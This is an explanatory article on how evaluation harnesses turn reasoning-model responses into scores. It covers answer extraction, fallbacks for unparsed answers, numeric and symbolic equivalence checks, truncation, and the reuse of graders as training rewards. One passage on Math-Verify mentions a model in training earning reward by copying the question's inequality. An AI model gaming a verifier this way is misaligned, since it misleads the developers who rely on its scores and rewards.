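# Why reasoning-model scores change between evaluation harnesses: answer parsing, graders and portable reward functions

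## How a model's response becomes a score

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long stretch of working before it answers. Researchers compare such models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers, and publish the share that each model gets right. An evaluation harness is the software that prompts a model on a benchmark, collects its responses, grades them and reports a score. Its grader compares each response with the reference answer (the answer stored with the problem) and marks it right or wrong. Different harnesses often contain different graders, so the same response can earn different scores, and a model's published result depends on the harness as well as the model.

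Most measurements of this come from mathematics, where answers are short enough for a program to check, and from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Two benchmarks are used very often. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems that researchers at OpenAI set aside from MATH, a larger collection of competition problems. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students with 30 problems a year, and a label such as AIME24 gives the year. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) points out that one AIME problem is therefore worth 3.3 percentage points. One MATH-500 problem is worth 0.2. AIME answers are always whole numbers from 0 to 999. MATH-500 answers can be fractions, intervals or algebraic expressions, so a grader has more chances to make mistakes, but each mistake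 changes the score far less.

### One problem, from prompt to verdict

An invented problem is to find the probability of getting at least two heads in three tosses of a fair coin. Four of the eight equally likely outcomes qualify, and the stored reference answer is 1/2.

The harness first puts the problem in a prompt template, a stock text with a gap for the question. The template usually asks for the answer in a fixed form, such as inside LaTeX's `\boxed{}` command or on a last line that begins "Answer:". The format contract is the format that the prompt asks for and the grader expects. Templates differ in what they ask for. For multiple-choice questions, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, tried a wording recommended by the Qwen3 models' developers, which asks for just the option letter in a field named "answer".

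The harness also determines the generation settings. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token (a word or piece of a word) is, top-p excludes the least likely tokens, and a token limit caps the length of the response. Jo and colleagues ran five open models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, and stopped each response at 4,096 tokens to save computing costs. Bespoke Labs chose a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 32,768 tokens for AIME24 in its harness, evalchemy. Both choices are defensible, but a model that needs 10,000 tokens to finish a hard problem can do so only under the longer limit.

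The model's response to the coin problem might list the eight outcomes, calculate a 3/8 chance of exactly two heads, then reread the question, add the case of three heads and count again. A special marker ends this reasoning, and a short final passage follows, ending in `\boxed{0.5}`. Some harnesses delete everything before the marker, so the grader receives only the final passage. Since version 0.4.12, lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open harness, has required users to name the marker whenever the model's thinking mode is on (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026, *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* release notes). Before that, a faulty configuration could fail without an error message.

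Next, answer extraction selects the part of the response to treat as the final answer. Here, a rule that looks for the box and a rule that takes the last number in the text both return 0.5. If the response had broken off halfway, the last-number rule might well have returned 3/8.

The equivalence check must now determine whether the extracted answer, 0.5, means the same as the reference, 1/2. A string grader that strips spaces and LaTeX formatting from both answers and compares the remaining characters would find a difference and mark the response wrong. A numeric grader would convert both answers to 0.5 and mark the response right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, introduces the problem with this same pair of answers.

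The string grader is fast and hardly ever accepts a wrong number. If the problem had asked for an exact fraction, it would arguably have been right to reject 0.5, though for the wrong reason. The numeric grader needs a tolerance for cases where, for example, the reference is 1/3 and the model writes 0.333, and a generous tolerance accepts wrong answers. Symbolic comparison, which does algebra on the two expressions, avoids some of this but has other difficulties. Neither the string grader nor the numeric grader has a bug in the ordinary sense. They reflect different decisions about what counts as an answer, and readers can't tell from the published score which decision was made.

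Suppose instead that the model had hit the token limit before it reached the box. Extraction would find nothing, so the grader would need a fallback rule for responses without a recognisable answer. Jo and colleagues counted these as wrong, but a loose extraction rule can undermine that policy by extracting an answer the model never gave. The flexible rule they adapted from lm-evaluation-harness originally tended to pick up the last capital letter of any text, which is close to guessing on a multiple-choice question. In these tests, between 2.8% and 6.8% of outputs, depending on the model, never reached the end of their reasoning, which is too many to ignore.

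Finally the harness averages the verdicts. Because sampling is random, many developers generate several responses to each problem. With N problems and K responses to each, and with v<sub>ij</sub> equal to 1 if the grader accepts response j to problem i and 0 otherwise, the usual score is

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} v_{ij}$$

This estimates the chance that a single response to a randomly chosen problem will pass the grader. Hochlehnert and colleagues found values of K from 1 to 64 in the evaluations they collected, and they recommend at least ten runs. More runs reduce random variation in the score but don't correct a systematic grading error. If a model always writes its answer to one AIME problem in a form that the grader rejects, the score falls by the full 3.3 points whether K is 1 or 64.

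### Counting a grader's mistakes

A false negative is a correct answer that the grader rejects, as the string grader did with 0.5 above. A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts. Invented counts for one run of MATH-500 show how both errors affect a score.

| | Answer is correct | Answer is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 360 | 2 (false positives) | 362 |
| Grader rejects | 40 (false negatives) | 98 | 138 |
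| Total | 400 | 100 | 500 |

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 360 out of 362, or 99.4%. Recall is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, here 360 out of 400, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, here 2 out of 100, or 2%. The reported score equals the true accuracy times the recall, plus the share of answers that are wrong times the false positive rate. In this example, the model solved 80% of the problems, but the harness reports 72.4%. At a given recall, the grader rejects more correct answers from a model that solves more problems.

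The invented numbers are close to real ones. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based graders reach a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics, with an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. Recall drops to between 0.35 and 0.58 on general-science questions, so the mathematics figures may not hold for other subjects. A grader's apparent error rate also depends on the denominator. In the table, the grader rejects only 10% of correct answers, yet 40 of its 138 rejections, or 29%, are mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% of which were correct. That figure is a share of rejections, not of correct answers, so it does not imply a recall of about 60%.

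All of these counts depend on knowing which answers are correct. Human annotators or a more careful checker decide this, and sometimes the reference answer itself is wrong. The counts also depend on what the score is meant to credit. Gupta and Joshi note that if the aim is to credit valid reasoning, a correct answer that rests on flawed steps is a false positive. Most mathematics harnesses check only the final answer.

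### The harnesses in use

Hochlehnert and colleagues tabulated how the developers of 21 open-weight reasoning models evaluated them on AIME24. The developers used seven named frameworks, and custom code for four of the models. Five open harnesses recur in this literature, but not all are equally well maintained.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains lm-evaluation-harness, which Jo and colleagues describe as the de facto community standard. The package page of Gao, Tow and colleagues' *Language Model Evaluation Harness* (2024) lists version 0.4.13, dated August 31, 2026. The Shanghai AI Laboratory was still announcing additions to its harness, OpenCompass, on September 30, 2026. EvalScope is the most recently updated of the five. The ModelScope community released version 1.15.0 on November 13, 2026, after introducing published evaluation versions in August to make results easier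 to reproduce.

Hugging Face has released new versions of lighteval more slowly. *lighteval 0.13.0* (Habib, Fourrier and Wolf, 2025), released in November 2025, was still the newest version in April 2026. Development apparently continues, since the profile *huggingface/lighteval* on the tracking site beam showed a change less than three weeks old in October 2026.

It is unclear whether Evalchemy, from the DataComp community and Bespoke Labs, is still actively maintained. The *Evalchemy* record on the software index ecosyste.ms showed no code changes between late June and the start of September 2025. In January 2026 an outside contributor, hjenryin (2026), pointed out in *Improved logging to support lm-eval>=0.4.8* that Evalchemy still depended on version 0.4.7 or older of lm-evaluation-harness, on which it is built. A maintainer welcomed the proposed fix, but it had not been merged by February.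 Anyone planning to rely on Evalchemy in late 2026 should first check whether it has been. HELM, another open harness, will get no new features under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, which took effect on June 1, 2026.

Bug fixes in a harness can change scores. The May 2026 release of lm-evaluation-harness fixed a preprocessing step that had corrupted answer text containing brackets in GPQA, a multiple-choice science benchmark. Installations pinned to an older version do not get such fixes. The name of a harness also does not always identify the grader, because EvalScope can pass a whole evaluation to OpenCompass. Readers therefore need to know at least the harness, its version and the backend that ran the evaluation to tell how a set of answers was graded.

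### The same program as a training reward

Developers also use graders to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model samples several responses to a problem, and an automatic check gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then makes the better-rewarded kinds of response more likely. Gupta and Joshi trace the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and credit the DeepSeek-R1 model with making the approach popular. DeepSeek-R1 used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with the others in its group. For a group of G responses with rewards r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>G</sub>, the advantage of response i is

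$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s + \epsilon}$$

where m is the group's average reward, s is the standard deviation of its rewards and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage pushes the model towards responses of that kind and a negative one pushes it away.

A grader, which training papers usually call a verifier, does the checking in this process. For mathematics, it extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference. Training and evaluation often use the same grading code. The developers of DeepScaleR and FastCurl, two of the reinforcement-learning models in Hochlehnert and colleagues' table, measured them on AIME24 with verl, a training library. OpenCompass publishes a grading model, CompassVerifier, whose title describes it as being for both evaluation and "outcome reward", meaning a reward for the final answer. Reusing a grader saves work and keeps the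 training target in line with the test. However, a wrong verdict that changes an evaluation score by only a fraction of a point also affects what the model learns when the same grader is used in training.

If training samples eight responses to the coin problem, and five end in 1/2, one ends in 0.5 and two are wrong, the numeric grader gives six of them a reward of 1. The group average is 0.75, and the response that ends in 0.5 gets an advantage of about +0.58. The string grader rewards only five, so the average is 0.625 and the same response gets an advantage of about −1.29, the same as the two wrong ones. If all eight responses ended in 0.5, the string grader would give every one of them 0. No response would then differ from the group average, and the model would learn nothing from the problem even though all eight answers were correct.

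## Finding the final answer in a long response

The final answer is hard to extract because a reasoning model's response usually contains several possible answers, including intermediate results and guesses that are later discarded.

Suppose the reasoning on the coin problem reads "The answer is 3/8. Wait, three heads also counts, so 4/8." After the marker that ends the reasoning, the model writes "The probability is `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`. With four tosses it would be 11/16." A person would take 1/2 as the final answer. The table shows what some common rules return, assuming they recognise both plain and LaTeX fractions.

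| Rule | Applied to the whole response | Applied only to the text after the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Take what follows "answer is" | 3/8 | nothing |
| Take the first fraction | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| Take the last fraction | 11/16 | 11/16 |
| Take the box, up to the first closing brace | `\frac{1` | `\frac{1` |
| Take the box, up to the matching brace | 1/2 | 1/2 |

### Answer phrases and boxes

A phrase rule searches the response for fixed wording, such as "The answer is" or "Answer:", and returns what follows. It seldom picks up a stray number, but it can return nothing if the model words its conclusion differently or puts bold type or LaTeX between the phrase and the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens with eight open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection from the multiple-choice knowledge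 benchmark MMLU. The paper's patterns found no answer in 0.6% of responses to prompts that fixed the answer format, and in 8.2% of responses to prompts for step-by-step reasoning.

Those misses hid a benefit of reasoning. When the patterns extracted the answers, the models averaged 57.6% with step-by-step reasoning and 57.7% with the fixed format. When a language model trained for extraction extracted them from the same responses, the averages were 60.3% and 58.0%. Prompts that fix the format make extraction easier, but they may also lower a model's accuracy.

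A phrase rule can also extract too much text. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt asked for a source marker after the answer, and the parser included the marker in the answer. The parser accepted 154 of 400 responses when the prompt contained no hint, and none of 400 when it contained a wrong hint. After the researchers deleted the marker and reran the same parser, all 800 responses were correct. The apparent 38.5-point loss of accuracy came from a change in how often the models added the marker when given the hint.

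A box rule returns the contents of `\boxed{}`. It works well if the prompt asks for a box and the rule counts braces, since a fraction such as `\frac{1}{2}` has braces of its own. In multiple-choice tests, the box may contain the wording of an option instead of its letter, as Jo and colleagues show with a Qwen3-32B response.

Developers also have to decide which box to grade when a response contains several. In *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026), the grader takes the last box and counts a failed extraction as incorrect. The parser in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also starts from the last box, but moves back until it finds one with a valid label. If none does, it takes the last label word anywhere in the output. When a valid box is followed by a malformed one, the first method therefore marks the response incorrect, while the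 second may give it full credit.

### First match or last match

Keeping the last match works for a model that corrects itself, since the correction comes after the mistake. It fails when a model answers first and explains afterwards. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that grok-4.3 sometimes did this in a rating task. On 25 of 2,400 trials, the last-number rule recorded a number from the explanation, such as an endpoint of the rating scale, instead of the answer. In 14 of those trials, the wrong number was within the permitted range, so a range check could not have caught it.

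Keeping the first match fails when the model discusses other candidates before it answers. On SECURE, a cybersecurity benchmark, the model Primus-Merged answered multiple-choice questions with free-form explanations, and the grader took the first option letter in each explanation as the answer. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, found a 48-point gap between this model and its peers, which they attribute to the format mismatch.

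Single letters are especially easy to misread. One of Jo and colleagues' rules took the last standalone capital from A to D, which in one response was the C in a unit of measurement. Questions that ask which option is *not* correct also make parsing harder, because the model discusses several correct options before answering.

The names of settings can mislead too. In lm-evaluation-harness, the filter `take_first` keeps the first of several responses to a question, not the first match within a response. The harness can also grade one task with a strict and a flexible filter at once, as its *scoring and metrics* page shows, so anyone who quotes a single score should name the filter.

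### The whole response or only the end

Deleting the reasoning before extraction removes most of the candidate answers that the model rejected, but the remaining text may not contain the full answer. In an AthenaBench task on identifying attack techniques, the extractor reads only the last line of the response. A model that names the right techniques earlier but leaves them out of that line gets no credit for them.

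CTI-Bench, another cybersecurity benchmark, has the opposite mismatch. Its prompt requires a coded severity rating on the final line, but its extractor takes the last such code anywhere in the response. Berriche and colleagues compared this rule with one that follows the prompt. The two rules gave different results for 30.4% of the model–question pairs in which at least one of them extracted a code.

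Some graders require the entire response to match the answer. RedSage-Bench reports several metrics on the same responses without naming an official score. Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when the whole response had to match and 80.0% when only the beginning did.

### A second model call

A harness can also use a second language model to extract the answer. This model receives the question and the response, and returns a letter, a number or a structured record that a program can check. It can handle wording that fixed patterns don't cover. In *LogicSkills* (2026), a check of 100 extractions found one clear failure and one ambiguous case.

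Long reasoning makes answers harder to extract for models as well as patterns. Molfese and colleagues had people extract the answers from 1,000 responses and used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, to measure agreement. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the patterns reached 84.3 on step-by-step responses. xFinder-Llama, an 8-billion-parameter extraction model, reached 89.7, and human annotators agreed with each other at 97.0.

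xFinder did worst on responses that contained no single answer. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses whose reasoning supported one option while the last line named another, and 1,000 that argued for several options. xFinder-Llama labelled 1.9% of the contradictory responses and 10.9% of the multiple-answer ones as having no valid answer, and it assigned an option to the rest.

An extraction model may also solve the question itself. In another test, Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder ambiguous responses that did not choose an option. On ARC, a set of school science questions, xFinder-Llama named an option for up to 67.6% of these responses, and 82.3% of the options it named were correct. A model could therefore have scored well without choosing any answers. xFinder-Qwen, which has 500 million parameters, named an option more often under one prompt, but its choices were correct about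 as often as random guesses.

*TS-Skill* (2026), a benchmark on time-series data, gives its extraction model a template of the reference answer with the values hidden. The extractor therefore can't copy the reference, but it still receives the question and could in principle solve it.

### How extraction rules change rankings

Jo and colleagues applied five extraction rules to five reasoning models on MMLU. Qwen3-8B ranked first under a strict phrase rule, but behind both larger Qwen3 models under a rule that accepted more phrasings. The differences were even larger on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems with numerical answers. The table gives percentage scores for four of the models. The two R1 models are small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

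| Rule on GSM8K | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict phrase | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Flexible search | 33.3 | 19.3 | 69.2 | 85.1 |
| Format requested in the prompt | 93.5 | 88.6 | 54.8 | 85.8 |
| Many answer phrases | 89.6 | 91.9 | 63.1 | 83.4 |
| Answer Regeneration | 95.0 | 91.1 | 76.0 | 91.1 |

R1-Llama-8B is 36 points ahead of Qwen3-32B under the flexible search and 39 points behind it under the rule with a requested format. That rule also adds an instruction to the prompt, so its scores reflect the changed prompt as well as the extraction. But extraction alone can have a large effect. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored one fixed set of GSM8K responses with three extractors and found a gap of almost 36 points.

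Answer Regeneration, in the last row, is the remedy Jo and colleagues propose. The harness turns off the model's thinking mode and sends it the original prompt and the full response, followed by the word "Answer:". For multiple-choice questions, the harness compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options. For other questions, it applies a simple rule to the short new output.

On MMLU this method beat the best hand-written rule for every model, by 1.2 to 5.0 points, and it ranked the three Qwen3 models in order of size. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with more options, Qwen3-32B scored 77.0% with this method and 72.1% with the harness's own rule. Qwen3-8B on GSM8K was an exception, scoring 0.8 points higher with the rule that has many answer phrases.

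The human checks are stronger evidence of better extraction than higher scores or a ranking in order of model size, neither of which proves it. Jo and colleagues labelled 300 MMLU responses on which the rule and the second call disagreed, and the second call matched the human label far more often than the rule did. In the disputed GSM8K cases they checked, the second call was right 16.3% of the time and the rule 6.1%, so both were wrong in most of them.

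The method requires one extra model call per response. The new output is short, but the model has to process the entire reasoning text again. A smaller model can do this with less compute. Qwen3-32B's responses scored 86.3% when Qwen3-0.6B regenerated the answers, against 87.1% when Qwen3-32B regenerated its own.

However, the choice of second model can affect the score. R1-Llama-8B's responses scored 68.8% when that model regenerated its own answers and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B regenerated them. Part of the difference may come from Qwen3-8B's own knowledge, given what Molfese and colleagues found with xFinder. Jo and colleagues recommend using the same model for both steps, but acknowledge that a regenerated answer sometimes differs from one the model had stated outright.

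### When extraction finds no answer

Any extraction rule sometimes finds no answer, and the fallback then determines whether the response is marked correct. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, studied this with five open vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They generated the responses at temperature 0, stored them, and graded them with the released scorers of eight peer-reviewed benchmarks. To isolate the fallback's effect, they kept each benchmark's parser and changed only what happened after it failed.

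Three of the eight scorers choose the option whose spelling is closest to the response. Two choose at random, and one always answers "yes". MathVista's scorer has a language model extract the answer, then looks for the closest spelling. MathVision's scorer marks an unparsed response wrong.

Apart from ScienceQA, the fallback affected scores most on MMAD, a benchmark about defects in industrial parts. Its scorer falls back to the closest option, however poor the match. When a model answered a yes-or-no question about a defect with "The object is a nail", the scorer recorded "Yes" and marked the response correct. With this fallback, Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% and Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1%. When unparsed responses were marked wrong, the two models scored 44.4% and 52.2%, about 21 and 22 points lower. The other three models gave clean option letters, and their scores did not change.

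The size of the error depends on how the fallback guesses. Pixtral-12B failed to give a letter on 29% of MMAD questions, and Gemma-4-E4B failed on 27% of those in MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions. But MMMU's random fallback added only 4 points, because random guesses are spread over all the options. MMAD's spelling rule tends to choose "Yes", which is often the right answer in that benchmark.

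On ScienceQA, a small flaw in the scorer's pattern sent correct answers to the fallback, which replaced them with random ones. The pattern matches "The answer is X." with a bare letter, but the models mostly wrote "The answer is (X)." Extraction failed on 507 of Llama-3.2-11B's responses, and 460 of those used the parentheses. Accepting both forms and marking the remaining failures wrong raised the model's score from 44.8% to 74.3%. The size of the gain depends on the prompt, since a different one might have produced the bare letter more often.

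A fallback can also introduce errors after extraction has succeeded. The spelling rule in PMC-VQA, a medical benchmark, runs on every response. On 153 of 600 questions, it replaced the parser's correct reading of Llama-3.2-11B's answer with a different option.

Hasan and Lwowski also tested a reasoning model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on MMAD. It always complied with the format, so the fallback never ran, but its reasoning repeats the list of options before giving an answer. Eleven of MMAD's thirteen released scripts keep the last matching letter, which gives the model a score of 78.4%. The other two keep the first, which lowers the score on the same responses to 68.9%. Reporting only the rate of failed extractions would not reveal this 9.5-point difference.

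### Why marking unparsed answers wrong is not neutral

Marking an unparsed response wrong avoids inventing an answer. MathVision's parser failed on 54% to 69% of responses, depending on the model, but its fallback added nothing to any score. However, the rule treats a correct answer in unexpected wording the same as no answer. In a sample of 110 unparsed MMAD responses that people had labelled, 17% stated the correct option in words, for example "No." without a letter. The spelling rule erred in the other direction, marking 72% of the sample correct although only 23% of the responses gave any option as a final answer.

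Let u be the share of responses from which the grader extracts nothing, a the accuracy on the rest, k the number of options, and c the share of unparsed responses that do contain the correct answer. If extraction from the other responses is accurate, a careful human reader would report

$$S_{\text{reader}} = (1-u)a + uc$$

Marking unparsed responses wrong gives a score of (1 − u)a, which is right only if c is zero. Guessing at random instead adds u/k on average, and excluding these responses gives a. With u at 20%, a at 80% and four options, the three methods give 64%, 69% and 80% respectively. If half of the unparsed responses contain the correct answer, a careful reader would give a score of 74%. Because both u and c vary between models, applying the same method to every model can still favour one over another.

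Dropping unparsed responses can greatly inflate a model's score. In one CTI-Bench task, Gemma-4-31B gave two parseable answers to 1,000 questions. Both were correct, so it scored 100% under the benchmark's formula. Berriche and colleagues point out that counting all 1,000 questions would give 0.2%.

Graders can avoid parsing by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each option letter, but this method has its own bias. On OmniMedVQA, a medical benchmark, Llama-3.2-11B gave "A" the highest probability on 76.5% of 600 questions, although A was correct on only 29%. The model scored 40.3% with this method and 56.5% under the spelling rule.

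### Responses that stop too early

Jo and colleagues applied each model's best extraction rule to truncated responses, in which the reasoning had not finished. For R1-Llama-8B, the best rule was the flexible search for option letters. It found an answer in 92% of these responses. The answers were correct in 26.6% of all the truncated responses, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

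Other graders have credited answers the model never gave. When Verma ran Qwen3-8B in thinking mode with a limit of 256 tokens, every response hit the limit during the reasoning. The model still scored 8.4% on GSM8K, presumably because the extractor took numbers from the unfinished working. In Berriche and colleagues' audit, the SecEval benchmark limited GPT-5.4's output to five tokens, below the provider's minimum of 16. Every request failed, but letters in the error messages matched the correct answers often enough for the grader to report 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

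Marking truncated responses wrong avoids such accidents, but the score then depends on how briefly a model reasons as well as how often it is right. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open models with a limit of 4,096 tokens. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the limit cut off 59.7% of Qwen3-32B's responses but only 0.5% of Llama-3.3-70B's. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS-20B led with about 71% when truncated responses counted as wrong, but Qwen3-32B led with 86.7% on the problems that all four models finished.

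Guedes de Souza and Panisson regard both comparisons as legitimate, since some users need an answer within a fixed limit. However, counting only finished responses skews the sample toward easier problems, which models are more likely to finish. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that at a limit of 512 tokens, 99.0% of finished GSM8K responses were correct, but only 31.8% of truncated ones were. Differences in problem difficulty probably explain some of that gap.

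The token limit is itself a harness setting, and even a high limit cuts off some responses, which the parser must then handle. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), a limit of 32,768 tokens cut off fewer than 1% of responses on MATH-500, but between 6.8% and 11.4% of the reasoning models' responses on AIME.

Better parsing can't recover an answer that the model never wrote, so some researchers change how they collect answers. In *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), short output limits left about 95% of the responses from two reasoning models unparseable. The researchers then let the models finish reasoning and used a second call to return the chosen option in a fixed structure. This made 96% to 100% of responses usable for every affected model. In *Same question, different history* (2026), GLM-5.1 completed only about 23% of its answers. Turning off its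 reasoning raised this to about 95%, but the test then measured the model in its non-reasoning mode.

### Stronger models

Better instruction-following removes part of the problem. In *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026), the grader could parse 789 of 792 mathematics outputs in the main test, and a later re-scoring of all 804 stored outputs changed no verdict. Larger models' answers are also often easier to parse, but not always. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that, on GPQA, patterns failed on 12.5% of responses from Gemma-3 with 1 billion parameters and 3.6% with 27 billion. For the Apertus models, the failure rate rose from 4.9% at 8 billion parameters to 21.2% at 70 billion.

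Recent commercial models still return answers in the wrong format. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of cultural knowledge, reports unparseable responses from Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers first tried more permissive parsing patterns, then resent the original prompts wherever parsing still failed. None of the new responses could be parsed, which suggests that repeating a prompt does not help when the mismatch is systematic.

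Hasan and Lwowski expect that as models improve, the errors will come from the parser rather than the fallback, because a model that always gives an answer may still mention several candidates first. They tested only small open models, but Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) found in *The IOL-AI Challenge* that parsing also matters for much stronger ones. They gave 15 models the problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. Their automatic grader compared lists of answers by position, so a missing or shifted line could make it mark every later answer in the list wrong.

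Sánchez and colleagues then added a parser that repaired superficial faults, such as item labels inside the answers. On a 100-point scale that combines exact matches with character overlap, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 61.0 to 75.1. Gemini 3.6 Flash rose from 49.6 to 56.4, overtaking GPT-5.6 Sol, which stayed at 52.2. The contest had only 14 tasks, so repairing a few lists could change a score substantially.

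## Comparing the extracted answer with the reference

A mathematics grader can check an extracted answer against the reference in four main ways. It can compare the two texts character by character, compare them after removing differences in spacing and notation, convert both to numbers and allow a small difference, or test whether they are equivalent as algebraic expressions. The table applies a typical version of each method to invented pairs of answers.

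| Reference | Extracted answer | Exact string | Normalised string | Number, tolerance of 0.01% | Algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | reject | accept | accept | accept |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | reject | reject | accept | accept |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 10000 | 10001 | reject | reject | accept | reject |
| (x − 1)² | x² − 2x + 1 | reject | reject | no verdict | accept |

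The only plainly wrong answer in the table is 10001, and only the numeric method accepts it.

Many graders chain the methods, starting with the one that needs the least computation, and accept an answer as soon as one method finds a match. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, a simplified copy of the Qwen2.5-Math grader, uses both numeric comparison and algebra. Chaining reduces false negatives, but it also accepts every wrong answer that any one of the methods accepts.

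### Comparing strings

The grader math_dapo comes with the DAPO-Math training problems and offers two kinds of string comparison. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* (2025) is a copy of it. The strict mode searches the last 100 characters of the response for a boxed answer, which must match the reference exactly. A comment in the file gives the length of the longest MATH-500 answer as 159 characters, so the strict mode would mark that answer wrong even if the model reproduced the reference.

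The default mode takes the text after the last "Answer:" and keeps only what follows the last equals sign. It deletes spaces, dollar signs and a long list of units and words, including "mph", "meals" and "childrentickets", then does the same to the reference and compares the two strings. Four invented pairs illustrate these rules.

| Reference | Extracted answer | Reference after normalisation | Answer after normalisation | Verdict |
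|---|---|---|---|---|
| `\frac{1}{2}` | `\dfrac{1}{2}` | `\frac{1}{2}` | `\dfrac{1}{2}` | reject |
| `a+b` | `a + b` | `a+b` | `+b` | reject |
| `1,2` | `12` | `12` | `12` | accept |
| `x=3, y=5` | `x=4, y=5` | `5` | `5` | accept |

The copy has no rule for `\dfrac`, which prints the same fraction as `\frac`, only larger. In the second pair, a rule meant to delete the English article "a" deletes a variable. The comma rule, meant to make 1,000 match 1000, turns a list of two numbers into a single number. Such errors are probably rare on the problems the developers had in mind, but a rule that prevents one false negative can create a false positive elsewhere, so a longer list of rules does not necessarily make a better grader.

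String comparison works best when answers are plain numbers. *When2Think* (2026) reports that a string-based check did worst on the geometry and precalculus problems in MATH-500, where many answers are vectors or expressions. Adding an algebraic check recovered much of the loss.

### Allowing a numerical tolerance

A numeric grader with relative tolerance τ accepts the answer a for the reference r if

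$$|a-r| \le \tau\,|r|$$

Suppose the model's answer is too large by one, so a = r + 1. The left side is then 1, and the grader accepts the answer whenever r is at least 1/τ. With a tolerance of 0.0001, or 0.01%, that threshold is 10,000, so the grader accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000 but rejects 1,001 when the reference is 1,000. For a reference of one million, it accepts any answer within 100.

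Xin (2026) found this threshold in *Where the Verifier Fails* when testing a chained grader that compares answers as strings, then as numbers, then algebraically. The grader rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers whose references were below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose references were 10,000 or more. Its overall error rate of 16.0% is therefore the share of these large references in the test. The rate would be zero on AIME, where no answer exceeds 999, and could be far higher on a benchmark with many prices or populations.

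No single relative tolerance can accept 0.333 for 1/3 and reject 1,001 for 1,000, because both answers are off by 0.1%. A better rule compares whole numbers exactly and allows a tolerance only for decimals.

Some graders round instead. CAMEL-AI's *camel.verifiers.math* verifier, part of a toolkit for building AI agents, rounds decimals to six places by default. That keeps 10,001 and 10,000 distinct but turns both 0.0000001 and 0.0000002 into zero, so a physics benchmark with very small quantities would need a different setting.

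### Comparing expressions with SymPy

SymPy is a Python library that does algebra. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* is a widely used grader built on it, and works in three steps:

1. It searches the response with a series of patterns, from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern matches several times, it tries the last match first.
2. It cleans up the LaTeX and uses a formal grammar to turn the text into a SymPy expression.
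3. It compares this expression with the reference, first as normalised strings and then by structure, so that a + b equals b + a. If that fails, it compares numerical values to a set precision and tries to simplify the difference between the expressions to zero.

SymPy rewrites a reference of √8 as 2√2, so its difference from an answer of 2√2 is zero. To compare (x − 1)² with x² − 2x + 1, it first expands the square. Math-Verify compares matrices and finite sets element by element, and it stops computations that take too long.

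Math-Verify's verdict can depend on which of the two expressions is the reference. If the reference is the inequality 1 < x < 2 and the model answers with the interval (1, 2), Math-Verify accepts the answer. If the reference is the interval and the model answers with the inequality, Math-Verify rejects the answer by default. The developers chose this default because a problem may ask the model to solve an inequality, and a model in training could otherwise earn the reward by copying the inequality from the question. The default also rejects the answer of a model that solved the problem and wrote the solution as an inequality. A programmer who passes the two inputs in the wrong order changes some verdicts without causing an error.

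SymPy can't always simplify the difference between two equal expressions to zero. A grader can instead substitute sample values for the variables and compare the results. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) uses this procedure, taken from the grader of the ASyMOB benchmark, to check a model's calculations while the model is still writing. The checker has separate outcomes for expressions it can't evaluate and for checks that run out of time, so neither counts as a mathematical error. Agreement at a few points doesn't prove that two expressions are equal. For example, √(x²) and x agree at every positive value of x but differ at every negative one.

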